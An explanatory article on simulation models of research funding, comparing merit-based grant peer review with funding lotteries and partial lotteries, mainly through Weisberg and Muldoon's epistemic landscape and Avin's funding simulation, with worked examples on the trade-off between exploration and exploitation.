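# Peer review versus funding lotteries: what formal models say about research exploration

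## What question do these models ask, and what is a research landscape?

Organisations that pay for research usually receive more proposals than they can afford. Most choose by grant peer review, in which experts judge the proposals before the work starts and the funder pays for the ones they rate highest. Since the late 1990s a number of scientists and philosophers have argued that funders should settle some or all of these choices by drawing lots, and a few funders now do. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin 2018) lists several early cases, including the "Explorer Grants" that the Health Research Council of New Zealand opened in 2013 and a Volkswagen Foundation programme that adopted a draw in 2017.

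Nobody can rerun the same twenty years of science under different funding rules, so some researchers compare the rules using computer simulations. The modeller places valuable discoveries in an artificial field, and simulated researchers search for them. The modeller then measures how much they find when funding goes to the projects that look best, when a lottery decides, and when the funder combines the two.

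The simulations represent peer review as merit selection, a rule that funds the proposals with the highest estimated value. A funding lottery gives every eligible proposal the same chance. Real funders tend to prefer a partial lottery, which combines review with a random draw. *Funding Research Randomly*, a blog post from Justice Everywhere, describes a version in which a committee rejects only the worst applications and a draw picks among the rest. *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, from Research Professional News, reports that a panel at the Volkswagen Foundation filters out weak proposals, awards half the money to the strongest, and distributes the other half by lottery.

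A funding lottery sends money to some projects that look worse, but this isn't necessarily harmful, because a project's predicted value can differ from the value of its actual results. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin calls the first merit and the second impact. Experts may predict badly, and, less obviously, a funder can lose by following even sound predictions.

Suppose a funder can pay for ten projects a year. Familiar projects reliably produce results worth 5 units each. Unfamiliar ones produce nothing nine times in ten and 30 units the tenth time, an average of 3. A funder that selects on merit picks ten familiar projects and collects 50 units every year. Ten unfamiliar projects would produce only 30 units on average, but there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one would succeed, and a success would show the funder where to look next. If the projects close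 to it are worth 20 units each, the funder can collect 200 units a year from then on instead of 50. Merit selection misses this gain because reviewers score each proposal on its own result, not on what that result would teach about nearby projects. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If only one unfamiliar project in a thousand succeeded, familiar projects would remain the better choice for decades.

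Exploration means trying unfamiliar lines of research, and exploitation means getting more out of lines already known to be good. A field that explores too little ends up, as Avin puts it, choosing among a poor set of theories. If it explores too much, it accumulates too many half-checked ideas and neglects the good ones it has.

### Which mistake costs more

The simulations formalise an older dispute. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) held that scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. The first two criteria encourage conformity while originality rewards dissent, and he thought science needed this tension. On funding, though, he sided with conformity, holding that grants should follow scientific opinion and go to "the most promising scientists and subjects".

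Polanyi knew that this filter could remove good work as well as nonsense. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a physicist of high standing, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing improbably large energies to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the work, but none of them believed it or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring it, but he conceded that on other occasions opinion would be wrong and would suppress original work of real merit, at least for a time. "But these risks have to be taken," he wrote, because only the discipline of scientific opinion keeps out "cranks and dabblers". He added that grants that follow opinion serve science best only to the extent that opinion is a good judge of merit and promise.

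Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science at University College London, thinks peer review does far too much harm by cutting off research that would have succeeded. He first criticised the Research Assessment Exercise, the British system in which panels of academics graded university research. *Why Research Assessment Exercises Are a Bad Thing* (Gillies 2006) borrows a distinction from statistics. A funder makes a Type I error when it withdraws money from research that would have produced excellent results, and a Type II error when it keeps funding research that never produces any. Gillies imagines four research programmes working on the same problem, of which only the third will succeed. If the funder cancels the third to save money, the problem goes unsolved and the money spent on the other three is wasted. If it keeps all four and adds a fifth that is bound to fail, it spends a little more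 but the problem still gets solved.

Gillies's historical cases illustrate the same point with more at stake. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis worked at a Vienna maternity hospital where the death rate was 9.92 per cent in the clinic that trained medical students and 3.88 per cent in the one that trained midwives. He suspected that the students carried something on their hands from the dissecting room, and in 1847 he made everyone wash in disinfectant. The following year the rate in the students' clinic was 1.27 per cent. Most doctors still rejected his theory, and hospitals went without antisepsis for about twenty years. Gillies expanded the argument into a book in 2008. Evans's 2009 review, which shares the book's title, *How Should Research be Organised?*, highlights its comparison with a quality control system for diamonds. The system removed blemished stones but was eventually found to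 remove pink ones too, which are worth more than clear ones.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, Semmelweis had finished his work when his peers dismissed it, and so had Gillies's other examples, Copernicus and the logician Gottlob Frege. These cases bear on grant proposals only by analogy (if experts misjudge results, they will hardly judge plans better). Second, a fifth hopeless programme costs little because it is only one, but Gillies grants that people who reject the dominant view of their field usually are cranks. Polanyi's worry was that Type II errors would use up the budget, and they would if there were fifty hopeless programmes for every good one.

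Gillies (2014) says in *Selecting applications for funding* that the idea of awarding grants by lottery occurred to him only in 2012. Under his scheme, the funder checks that an application is in the field being funded and that the applicants are trained to do research in it. Applications that pass are called "serious", and if six serious applications compete for one grant, the funder rolls a die. Nobody assesses whether a project is likely to succeed. The training requirement keeps out cranks, whom Polanyi would have rejected because their ideas look unsound.

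Gillies gives two reasons for preferring a lottery to peer review. The first is that a lottery is cheaper. If researchers spend a tenth of their time reviewing one another, each hour of actual research costs about 11 per cent more than it appears to. His main reason is a bias in peer review that he traces to "researcher narcissism", the tendency of nearly all researchers to believe that their own approach is the best. A reviewer drawn at random from the field probably belongs to the majority school and so marks down a minority approach. This happens even if no reviewer dislikes new ideas. Applicants then learn which proposals win and write theirs to match.

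Gillies relies on the case of Harald zur Hausen, who shared in the 2008 Nobel prize for showing that a papilloma virus causes cervical cancer. In the early 1970s most of the field was looking for a herpes virus, and when zur Hausen criticised that view at a 1972 conference in Florida, the audience listened in silence. His university paid for his research, so he never had to apply for a grant. Gillies argues that reviewers at the time would surely have rated such an application low, and that the discovery would then have come much later. This is plausible but hypothetical, and we can't infer much from one dissenter who was right about how many others were wrong.

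A draw would not have guaranteed him a grant either. If 2 of 40 serious applications pursue the neglected idea and there is money for 10, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the two is funded. That is much better than no chance, but well short of Gillies's own standard that a good system should, as far as possible, fund every approach.

So the disagreement is about how much excellent work there is among the proposals that look unsound, how much better it is than ordinary work, and how much money is spent finding it. Neither anecdotes nor models can supply these quantities, but anyone who builds a model has to write down assumptions about them and can then work out what follows.

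### A map of possible projects

These models usually represent research as an epistemic landscape. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, trace the idea to the biologist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured the possible genotypes of a species as points on a map, with height representing fitness. On an epistemic landscape, each point is a possible project within one research topic, and nearby points are similar projects. The height of a point is its significance, meaning the value of the result the project would produce.

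A small grid shows how such a map can trap a sensible person. Each number is the significance of one project.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **3** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| **4** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher starts at A1, where the project is worth 1. She can see the squares that touch hers, including diagonals, and always moves to the best one if it is worth more than her own. She moves to B2, worth 2, and then to C3, worth 4. Every square around C3 is worth less, so she stays there. The best project on the map, worth 9, is four squares east at G3, but the way there leads through squares worth 1 and 0, so she will never find it even though she made the best available choice at every step. A colleague who follows the same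 rule but starts at F5 moves to G4 and then to G3.

C3 is a local peak, which means it is higher than everything next to it but lower than something further away. Moving to the best neighbour is pure exploitation, and it leads to whichever peak is uphill from the starting point. To reach G3, someone must either accept worse results for a while or start on the other side of the valley. A landscape is rugged if it has many separate peaks and a project's value is a poor guide to the value of its neighbours. Researchers still disagree about how rugged real fields are.

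### Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation

The philosophers Weisberg and Muldoon brought the landscape into the study of how scientists divide up their work in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Their landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, and a scientist who walks off one side reappears on the other. Each square is an "approach", a particular combination of research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Most of the map is flat ground with zero significance, but two smooth hills rise from it, one a little lower and broader than the other. The scientists start at random places on the flat ground and know only the parts of the map that they or others have visited.

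The simulated scientists come in three types. *Controls* ignore everybody else. A control walks in a straight line while the ground rises. If the ground falls, it steps back and picks a new random direction. On level ground, it has a 2 per cent chance in each cycle of trying a new direction. *Followers* look at the eight adjoining squares for any that someone has already visited, and move to one if it is more significant than their own. Otherwise they move to an unvisited neighbour, or stop if there is none. *Mavericks* avoid squares that others have visited, and move to one nobody has tried as long as their results are not getting worse.

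Weisberg and Muldoon first tested whether ten scientists of one type would find the tops of both hills. Ten controls did so in 95 of 100 runs, and the successful runs took a median of 2,553 cycles (in one cycle, every scientist takes a turn). Ten followers never found both tops, and 200 followers did so in only 12 per cent of runs. Ten mavericks succeeded in 99 per cent of runs and took 80 cycles on average.

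They also measured the share of all significant squares that a community visited, since much useful science happens on the slopes. Four hundred mavericks visited 90 per cent of these squares within 200 cycles. By contrast, 400 controls had visited 24 per cent after 500 cycles, and 400 followers were stuck at 17 per cent after 1,000.

Weisberg and Muldoon then tested mixed groups. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share from 17 to 28 per cent, and adding 10 to 100 followers raised it from 7 to 15 per cent. The gain was greater in the larger group, although it should have been about the same or slightly smaller there if the mavericks had only contributed their own discoveries. Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that the mavericks' trails were leading stranded followers to the hills, and they concluded that the best community contains many followers and a few mavericks.

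That conclusion needs an assumption from outside the simulation. In the simulation, groups made up only of mavericks outperform all others, which implies that every scientist should be a maverick. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes this implication to implausible modelling choices. Weisberg and Muldoon avoid it by assuming that mavericks' research costs more, because they cannot borrow techniques and equipment from earlier scientists. This assumption is reasonable, but their model does not include research costs.

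Alexander and colleagues found a more serious problem in the code, which did not carry out the rules in the article. A follower should have moved only to a visited square that was better than its own, but the program also let it move to one that was equally good. On flat ground, a lone follower therefore took one step, returned to the square it had just left, and kept moving between the two for the rest of the run. Controls on flat ground stood still in 98 per cent of cycles. With both rules corrected, ten controls found both summits in every run, while ten mavericks did so in only three-quarters of runs. Mixed groups still gained from extra mavericks, but the whole gain now came from squares the mavericks had visited. When 50 mavericks joined 100 followers, the followers' own share fell from 23 per cent to 21.

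The rescue of stranded followers was thus mostly a result of the bug that had stranded them. The broader idea has better support, since Thoma's alternative landscape model does show a benefit from combining scientists who explore with scientists who follow, subject to one restriction. Later modellers have kept using the map itself despite the dispute.

Weisberg and Muldoon's model also leaves out funding decisions, though, which is a more basic problem for the question of how to award grants. Every scientist works in every cycle of the simulation, on whatever the scientist's own rule selects, without applying for funding or being turned down. Avin finds that the earlier models of how scientists divide their labour, including those that study credit and communication instead of landscapes, all assume that scientists decide what research gets done. In fields that depend on grants, this is at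 best half true, because most proposals fail and the projects in them do not happen.

The omission also limits how the results could be used. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, points out that even if a field knew its ideal proportion of mavericks, it would have no obvious way to produce and keep that proportion, because researchers choose their own habits and the incentives to sustain such a mixture look weak. Money is easier to direct than habits. A funder cannot make the researcher at C3 more adventurous, but it can pay someone else to start at F5, if it has a reason to pick a project worth 1 in a part of the map that nobody has visited. Avin added a funder to the landscape model to choose which projects to support.

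## When did a lottery beat merit selection in the first funding simulation?

Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, began the model in his doctoral thesis, *Breaking the grant cycle* (2014), where he argues that nobody has enough information at the time of funding to judge what a project will be worth, because too many things affect its value and they change too quickly. A 2016 manuscript, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, compares four funding rules on one small and one large landscape. The version Avin published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in November 2017 adds a fifth rule and several more experiments. The 2016 and 2017 versions use different settings, which helps show what the lottery's success depends on.

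### One year of grants

Each run starts with a new landscape, which the program creates by adding hills of random height and width at random places on a flat grid. In the published version there is one hill for every 100 squares and one researcher (or small research group) for every 200, so a landscape of 100 by 100 squares has 100 hills and 50 researchers. Weisberg and Muldoon's map was about that size and had two hills. Each researcher's position represents their current project, and each researcher has a grant that lasts between two and seven years. A run lasts 50 years, and each turn represents one year, compared with a few months in earlier landscape models.

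Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 20 of their grants end this year. The program then takes four steps.

1. It adds the significance of the 20 finished projects to a running total. The total after 50 years is the score for that funding rule.
2. Each of the 20 researchers looks at the eight adjoining squares and applies for a new grant to work on the most significant one.
3. Eighty newcomers also apply, each with a project at a random place on the map.
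4. The funder awards 20 grants. The 80 unsuccessful applicants leave the simulation for good, including any who had grants before.

The 80 researchers whose grants are still running stay where they are.

One applicant in five succeeds in the simulation. Avin chose this rate because it is close to that of many real funders, and he thinks such scarcity is part of the problem. In *Science funding is a gamble so let’s give out money by lottery* (2017), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he writes that a review panel in the 1970s might have funded 40 per cent of applications, enough for all the solid proposals and a few risky ones. Panels today can often fund only 20 per cent or less.

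The simulated researchers are equally able and share nothing until their grants end. Because ability does not vary, the model represents a funder that funds projects rather than people. Avin says his results do not extend to funders such as the Wellcome Trust, a large British charity that openly prefers to back people.

### Five rules for choosing

The funder can judge a project only if it lies within a certain distance, called the vision range, of a past or present one. In most of the published experiments, this range is two squares. No squares are visible at first. Each new project reveals the squares around it, 21 counting its own. The funder knows the exact significance of every visible square and nothing about the rest.

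| Rule | How the funder chooses | What the rule represents |
|---|---|---|
| *best* | Takes the most significant projects anywhere on the map | An ideal that no real funder could reach |
| *best_visible* | Discards every project outside the visible area, then takes the most significant of the rest | Grant peer review |
| *lotto* | Draws at random from all applicants | A funding lottery |
| *oldboys* | Renews every existing researcher and admits no newcomers | The most conservative policy possible |
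| *triage* | Awards half the grants by *best_visible* and half by lot among projects outside the visible area | A partial lottery |

*Best_visible* is the model's version of merit selection. It overstates the ability of real review panels in one respect, because it assumes they assess every familiar project without error and have all the information that past and present researchers have gathered.

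Avin's settings imply that the rules fund very different groups of researchers from the first round of awards. If 100 researchers start at random places on 20,000 squares, they reveal about 10 per cent of the map. When the first 20 grants end, all 20 holders propose visible projects, because they have moved only one square. Only about 8 of the 80 newcomers land in the visible area. Merit selection picks 20 winners from these 28 visible proposals, so at least 12 winners already had grants. Of the 80 applicants rejected, 72 lose because the funder cannot see their projects, and only 8 because other projects are better.

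Under the lottery, about 4 of the 20 grants go to existing researchers and 16 to newcomers. Under triage, the funder picks the best 10 of the 28 visible projects and draws another 10 from the 72 it cannot see. So triage is stricter than merit selection about familiar work and more open to unfamiliar work.

### How projects gain and lose value

If significance never changed, every researcher who kept a grant would climb the nearest hill and stay at the top, repeatedly adding the same discovery to the total. Avin prevents this by letting finished projects change the landscape in three ways.

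The first change happens whenever a researcher finishes a project. The significance of the project's square falls to zero, because a discovery counts only once. The other two changes follow only major discoveries, which are projects worth more than 70 per cent of the highest value on the map. A major discovery lowers the significance of the squares around it, because similar work is now less original. It also adds a hill of random shape at a random place, which represents a new line of research opened up by the discovery. Avin's historical example is the work on DNA. Erwin Chargaff's experiment raised the perceived value of an experiment by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, which in turn affected the significance of James Watson and Francis Crick's work.

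The small map with a peak of 4 at C3 and a peak of 9 at G3 shows what happens when finished projects lose their value. A researcher at B2 finishes her project and adds 2 to the total, then moves to C3 and adds 4. C3 is now worth nothing, so she moves on to B3 and C4, which are worth 3 each. After those, her best option is worth 2. With a vision range of two squares, the funder cannot see column G from any of these positions. If a newcomer proposes G3, merit selection excludes the proposal, although it is worth three times as much as B3 or C4. A project at E3 would bring G3 into view, but E3 is worth 0, so the funder won't choose it while anything better is on offer. A lottery can fund projects outside the funder's view. Ten of the 35 squares lie on the larger hill, so a newcomer has better than one chance in four of starting there.

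### Small landscapes and large ones

The 2016 manuscript compares a landscape of 50 by 50 squares with one of 500 by 500. It tests every rule except triage, with a vision range of one square and five runs per rule. On the small landscape, merit selection, the lottery and *oldboys* finished close together, with the lottery slightly behind because it does not use past successes.

*Oldboys* did a little better than merit selection there, even though it ignores the quality of proposals. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* suggests that merit selection crowds researchers around the most promising projects. When one of them makes a breakthrough, the others are scooped, meaning their projects lose value while they are still working on them. *Oldboys* and the lottery leave researchers more spread out, so they lose less to scooping.

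On the large landscape, the lottery did far better than merit selection and *oldboys*. New hills there usually rose outside the visible area, where neither of those strategies could reach them.

The simulation's settings explain much of this contrast. In the manuscript, the number of researchers equals the size of the landscape raised to the power of three-quarters, so it grows more slowly than the landscape. If size means the number of squares, the small landscape had about 354 researchers, or one for every 7 squares, and the large one had about 11,180, or one for every 22. At the start, the funder could see roughly 72 per cent of the small landscape and 33 per cent of the large one. A new hill on the small landscape was therefore much more likely to appear where the funder could see it and merit selection could use it.

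In the published version, Avin tested a range of landscape sizes, again with five runs for each rule. The first experiment included only the loss of value in finished projects, and the second included all three kinds of change. The funding rule made a marked difference on landscapes of at least 100 by 100 squares, and random selection did much better than merit selection on large ones.

Avin's explanation is that explorers matter more when there is more ground to explore relative to the number of researchers. This fits the 2016 settings well but fits the published ones badly, because there the numbers of hills and researchers both grow in proportion to area, so each researcher has no more ground to cover on a large landscape than on a small one. Some of the growing gap could arise because the score is a sum over all researchers. The same advantage per researcher produces a bigger gap with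 the 112 researchers on a 150 by 150 landscape than with the dozen who would fit on a 50 by 50 one. Results from a dozen researchers also vary more by chance, and averaging five runs does little to reduce that variation.

This matters when we ask which real fields resemble the large landscapes. Avin points out that a landscape of 100 by 100 squares stands for 10,000 possible proposals on one topic. Funders group proposals broadly, and for a topic such as new cancer therapies he thinks 10,000 is if anything too few. But his model would put only 50 research groups on that landscape, and far more than 50 work on cancer therapies. If the share of the landscape that the funder can see is what matters, we need to know how many research groups there are for each possible project, and Avin gives no evidence for his ratio of one group to 200 projects.

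### When full knowledge was no better than a draw

*Best* is meant to show how well a funder could do if it knew the significance of every project on the map. It came first when only finished projects lost value, although its lead over the next rule varied. With all three kinds of change, it did no better than the lottery or triage on large landscapes, given the variation between runs.

This result is surprising because the funder can see everything. A likely reason is that the funder picks the *best* projects by their value on the day of the award, while the total counts their value when the grant ends, two to seven years later. The funder ignores where other researchers are already working, so it can put several of them on the same high hill, and the first major discovery then reduces the value of the rest. Because it always chooses the highest squares, it also causes these losses more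 often than a lottery does.

The earlier version, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, does not show this result. There, *best* stayed ahead with all three kinds of change, and the explanation given was that a funder with full knowledge could find new hills wherever they appeared. Whether full knowledge helps depends on the settings, so it would be wrong to conclude that good information about proposals is useless in general. According to the published paper, researchers recognise that scientific value changes over time but have poorly characterised how.

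### Combining merit and chance

A pure lottery makes no use of what funded projects reveal. Suppose a newcomer lands by luck on the slope of a high, unexplored hill. When her grant ends, she applies to move uphill, but her chance of renewal is still only one in five, and if she loses, she leaves the field.

Avin designed triage to avoid this waste. Half of the money is allocated by lottery, which puts researchers in unseen parts of the map, where each project reveals up to 21 squares. The other half can then fund the best projects in those squares. Merit selection alone can widen the visible area only gradually, from its edge, while triage opens new visible areas all over the map.

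The third experiment repeated the comparison across landscape sizes with triage included, and triage did well. Sakamoto interprets the results as showing that triage was better than every other rule except the unattainable *best*. Avin is more cautious in *Science funding is a gamble so let’s give out money by lottery*. He considers two schemes. In one, experts remove the worst ideas and a draw decides among the rest. In the other, a small share of the money first goes to projects that the experts agree are good. He writes that he simulated both and that each looked better than the current system, but that the comparison between them was "inconclusive".

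The published experiment also divided the money in only one way, half by merit and half by lot. In the essay, Avin prefers to allocate most of it by lot, while in the paper he notes that some agencies allocate most of theirs by merit and reserve a little for risky research. A result for an even split does not show which of these is better, or whether a reserve of 5 or 10 per cent would bring most of the benefit.

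### How far the funder can see

The fourth experiment varied the vision range on a landscape of 150 by 150 squares, with all three kinds of change. The lottery beat merit selection when the range was two or three squares, but merit selection improved relative to the lottery as the range grew. At four and five squares, Avin claims an advantage over merit selection only for triage.

| Vision range | Squares that one project reveals | Share of the map visible at the start | Rules ahead of merit selection |
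|---|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 21 | 10% | Lottery and triage |
| 3 squares | 37 | 17% | Lottery and triage |
| 4 squares | 69 | 29% | Triage |
| 5 squares | 97 | 38% | Triage |

The two middle columns follow from the published settings, under which each project reveals a circle whose radius is half a square more than the vision range. They show how sensitive the model is to the vision range. Increasing it from two squares to four more than triples the area that each project reveals.

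Avin argues that a vision range of two squares is realistic by estimating how much a project changes with each move. Researchers move one square at a time because their equipment and habits hold them back, so even one square must be a sizeable change of project. He draws on a study of real reviewers by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, in which scores dropped sharply once more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature. If researchers know this, Avin reasons, they will change perhaps 30 to 50 per cent of the terms from one project to the next. A project one square away is then 50 to 70 per cent similar to the old one, and a project two squares away is 25 to 50 per cent similar. He puts the similarity at three squares at 6 to 25 per cent, which is too low for reviewers to accept, so he limits the range to two.

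The paper's range of 6 to 25 per cent for three squares looks like a slip, because that is the range for four. Three steps that each keep 50 to 70 per cent of the terms leave between 12.5 and 34 per cent. A proposal that is 34 per cent similar to past work has 66 per cent new terms, which is just inside the limit, so the argument supports a vision range of two or three squares. The lottery won at both, so the main result survives, but with less room for error than the paper suggests. If reviewers can see four squares, the simulation no longer clearly supports a pure lottery.

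It is also not entirely clear what the vision range measures. In the model, the funder rejects distant projects because it knows nothing about them. But Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, reads the Boudreau study as evidence that reviewers become more biased against a proposal as it gets further from what they know, while their uncertainty stays about the same. If so, the limit on vision partly represents unwillingness to fund unfamiliar work. A funder might be able to correct this unwillingness by changing how it uses reviewers' scores, but it cannot tell reviewers what nobody has yet discovered.

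### Steady results and renewed grants

A government agency has to defend its spending every year, sometimes grant by grant, so it might accept a lower total after 50 years in return for fewer failures. The fifth experiment, which Avin added after a referee raised this point, compares how much individual projects contributed under each rule on the landscape of 150 by 150 squares.

When only finished projects lost value, merit selection guaranteed minimum quality better than the lottery did. With all three kinds of change, this advantage shrank to little or nothing, and choosing merit selection would have left the agency with a much lower total. The projects that looked safe when they were funded were often close to other people's projects, so they were the most likely to lose value before they finished.

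The sixth experiment, on the same landscape and with all three kinds of change, measured how often existing researchers had their grants renewed. The renewal rate was 100 per cent by definition under *oldboys*, high under merit selection, and low under the lottery, triage and *best*. Avin suggests a cynical reason for an agency to want a high rate. If nobody can easily tell what a project contributed, the agency can promote its past awards as successes and keep paying the same people.

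The settings fix the rate under the lottery at about one in five, so its being low means little. Under *best*, the rate was low because a funder that could see the whole map usually preferred a newcomer to a researcher it had already funded. The existing researcher had used up the best square nearby and could move only one square at a time. Avin concludes that newcomers, who have no old investments to protect, are more likely to take up new or neglected topics.

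However, the model leaves out most of the reasons for renewing a grant. Real researchers gain skill and tacit knowledge, reuse their equipment, and may leave science if their careers are too insecure. The simulation applies no penalty for replacing an experienced researcher with a newcomer. Avin lists these benefits of renewal himself and accepts that they would count against his results.

### Assumptions that help the lottery

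Avin warns against using a single idealised model to shape policy directly. Several of his simplifications favour the lottery, and the most important is that newcomers can land anywhere on the map. Sakamoto objects that most new scientists train in existing laboratories and so begin near existing work. He argues that random placement is plausible only for people who arrive from other disciplines, and Sakamoto's own model also lets newcomers come from inside the field. Turnover strengthens the effect of random placement in Avin's model. Everyone who fails to win a grant leaves at once, so a lottery replaces about four-fifths of the researchers whose grants end, and their replacements start at random places. Much of the exploration in the model therefore comes from a constant supply of unrelated ideas, which a real lottery could not create if the applicants all proposed variations on familiar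 work.

The model also puts merit selection at a disadvantage by making the edge of the visible area a sharp cutoff. When the range is two, merit selection can never fund a project three squares from past work, however many grants are available and however poor the visible projects have become. Real reviewers sometimes back unfamiliar proposals. Avin calls the sharp boundary simplistic and says a better model would have the funder's estimates get gradually worse with distance. He left this out because it would have required much more computation.

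The program scatters both the hills and the first researchers at random, so unseen projects are at first exactly as good, on average, as familiar ones. They soon become better, because researchers use up the familiar projects and most new hills rise elsewhere. With one hill for every 100 squares, a randomly placed newcomer is on average only about five squares from the nearest hilltop. Polanyi and Gillies disagreed about how much good work there is among proposals that look unsound, and these settings are close to Gillies's view. The simulation has no cranks, and every newcomer can finish the project. In a real field, earlier scientists may have had good reasons to choose the ground that is now familiar.

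New hills also help the lottery, because they appear at random places. In the published model, a discovery is as likely to open up a line of research far away on the map as one nearby. Avin's historical example does not fit this well, since Chargaff, Hershey and Chase, and Watson and Crick all worked on DNA. If most new lines of research began close to the discoveries that prompted them, merit selection would find many of them without a lottery. Avin acknowledges that these processes favour diversity by lowering value nearby and raising it at places that may be far away, and he calls for research into how common and strong they are.

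Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, makes a related objection to the idea of isolated, exploratory projects. He argues that research projects share techniques, instruments and aims with many others, including some in different fields, and that these connections are what make a project interesting. One of his examples is George Beadle and Edward Tatum's 1940s experiment on the link between genes and enzymes. They grew a bread mould in media that lacked certain nutrients, and they chose vitamins that mattered to agriculture and the food industry. A reviewer who knew little about the genetic question could still have seen that the method would help measure vitamins in food.

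Bedessem thinks supporters of lotteries overestimate how often a project is too new for anyone to judge its interest. In the model's terms, he is saying that reviewers can see further than two squares, because a proposal that looks distant from known work in one respect is often close to it in another. A two-dimensional map can represent few such connections. His argument is qualitative, and we can't infer from one well-chosen case how far reviewers can see in general.

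Some of the model's simplifications favor merit selection. Merit selection makes no mistakes about the projects it can see, and nobody spends time writing or reviewing proposals. If the model included such mistakes and the time spent on proposals, merit selection would do worse, even on small landscapes, where the lottery trailed it only slightly.

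## Why can choosing the best-looking projects go wrong, and is randomness the cure?

Avin's lottery succeeded by sending researchers to parts of the map that the funder could not see, and it had 50 years to benefit from what they found. A funder that makes awards only once can't benefit later from such exploration. For that funder, if reviewers' scores are unbiased and equally reliable for every proposal, a lottery can't beat merit selection, even when the scores are mostly noise.

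### A single round of awards

Suppose 1,000 proposals compete for 200 grants. Their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. Each proposal's score is its true value plus a random error, which also follows a bell curve and averages 0.

The highest-scoring proposals are partly good and partly lucky, so their scores overstate their value. *How much do you believe your results*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about medical trials, calculates the size of this effect. If the errors vary as much as the true values, a score of 4 implies an expected value of only 2, a score of 3 implies 1.5, and a score of 2 implies 1. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the top-scoring proposals still have the highest expected value.

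The properties of the bell curve give the average true value of the 200 winners under each rule.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Fund the top 200 scores | Draw 200 by lot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0 |

As the errors grow, merit selection's lead over a lottery shrinks towards zero, but merit selection never does worse. A lead of 0.14 may not be worth what the review costs, which supports Gillies's point that lotteries are cheap, but not the claim that they discover more.

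A more general argument holds whatever information the funder has. A lottery picks one of many possible sets of winners, so its expected result is an average of what those sets would deliver. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so choosing at least one of those sets directly would do as well as the lottery. The same is true over many rounds, because a plan that uses chance is equivalent to an average of plans that don't. So if a lottery beats merit selection, merit selection must be choosing the wrong projects, and some other non-random choice would do at least as well as the lottery, though the funder may not be able to work out which one.

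In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) tested something close to the single-round case on real records. They ranked about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions by publications and citations in two successive five-year periods. Then they looked for the rule that, using scores from the first period, would have given the most money to researchers who ranked highly in the second. The best rule spent nothing on exploration. When they had the funder draw researchers by lot, with better odds for higher scores, the best version funded 5 of the 4,400.

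Sorzano and Pueche-Granados attribute this to the unequal distribution of scientific impact and to past performance partly predicting it. But their measure of success would produce much the same result without the inequality. It multiplies each person's share of the money by that person's later rank, so doubling a grant always doubles its contribution, and nothing learned in the period can improve a later award. They conclude that a funder has to add exploration as a separate aim, because pursuing impact alone will not produce it. That is true of a single round, but over several rounds exploration can itself increase impact.

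### What a grant can teach

A hypothetical funder makes ten grants a round for five rounds. Known projects are worth 5 each. Unseen projects are worth 1 each, but each has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a hill, after which all ten grants in every later round are worth 15 each. Funding only known projects yields 250 over the five rounds.

Now suppose the funder spends two grants a round on unseen work until it finds a hill. Each round of searching yields 42, with 40 from the eight known projects and 2 from the two unseen ones. The chance that neither unseen project reveals a hill is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Each round after a discovery yields 150.

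| Round | Chance that the funder is still searching | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42.0 |
| 2 | 81% | 62.5 |
| 3 | 66% | 79.1 |
| 4 | 53% | 92.6 |
| 5 | 43% | 103.5 |

The total is about 380, roughly 50% more than the funder gets from known work. A funder that selects on merit never starts the search, because it compares 1 with 5 in every round and always picks 5.

Searching is risky, though. In 43 per cent of cases the searching funder finds no hill in the first four rounds and finishes with 210, which is 40 less than it could have had for certain. The result also depends on how good the hill is. If the hill's projects are worth only 6, searching yields about 238 on average, less than the certain 250. Searching breaks even when they are worth about 6.7, so a discovery has to be roughly a third better than current work to make this search worthwhile.

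Whether to search also depends on how many rounds remain. With only one round, the funder would get 42 by searching and 50 by not searching. For the same reason, it should stop searching in the fifth round, when a discovery would come too late to use. Doing so raises the expected total from 380 to about 383. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an automated research system that divides a limited budget of experiments among competing plans. On eight tasks, a rule that adjusted its exploration to the remaining budget earned more than fixed rules ranging from uniform random choice to almost always using the best-looking plan. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic above.

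### When the scores themselves mislead

Merit selection can also go wrong within a single round if reviewers score some kinds of proposals less accurately than others. Suppose familiar proposals are worth 5 each and unfamiliar ones 6, but reviewers take 2 points off anything unfamiliar. A funder that awards ten grants by score will choose ten familiar projects, worth 50 in total. Choosing ten at random from a pool with equal numbers of both yields 55 on average. Adding the 2 points back to the unfamiliar proposals and then funding the ten with the highest scores yields 60.

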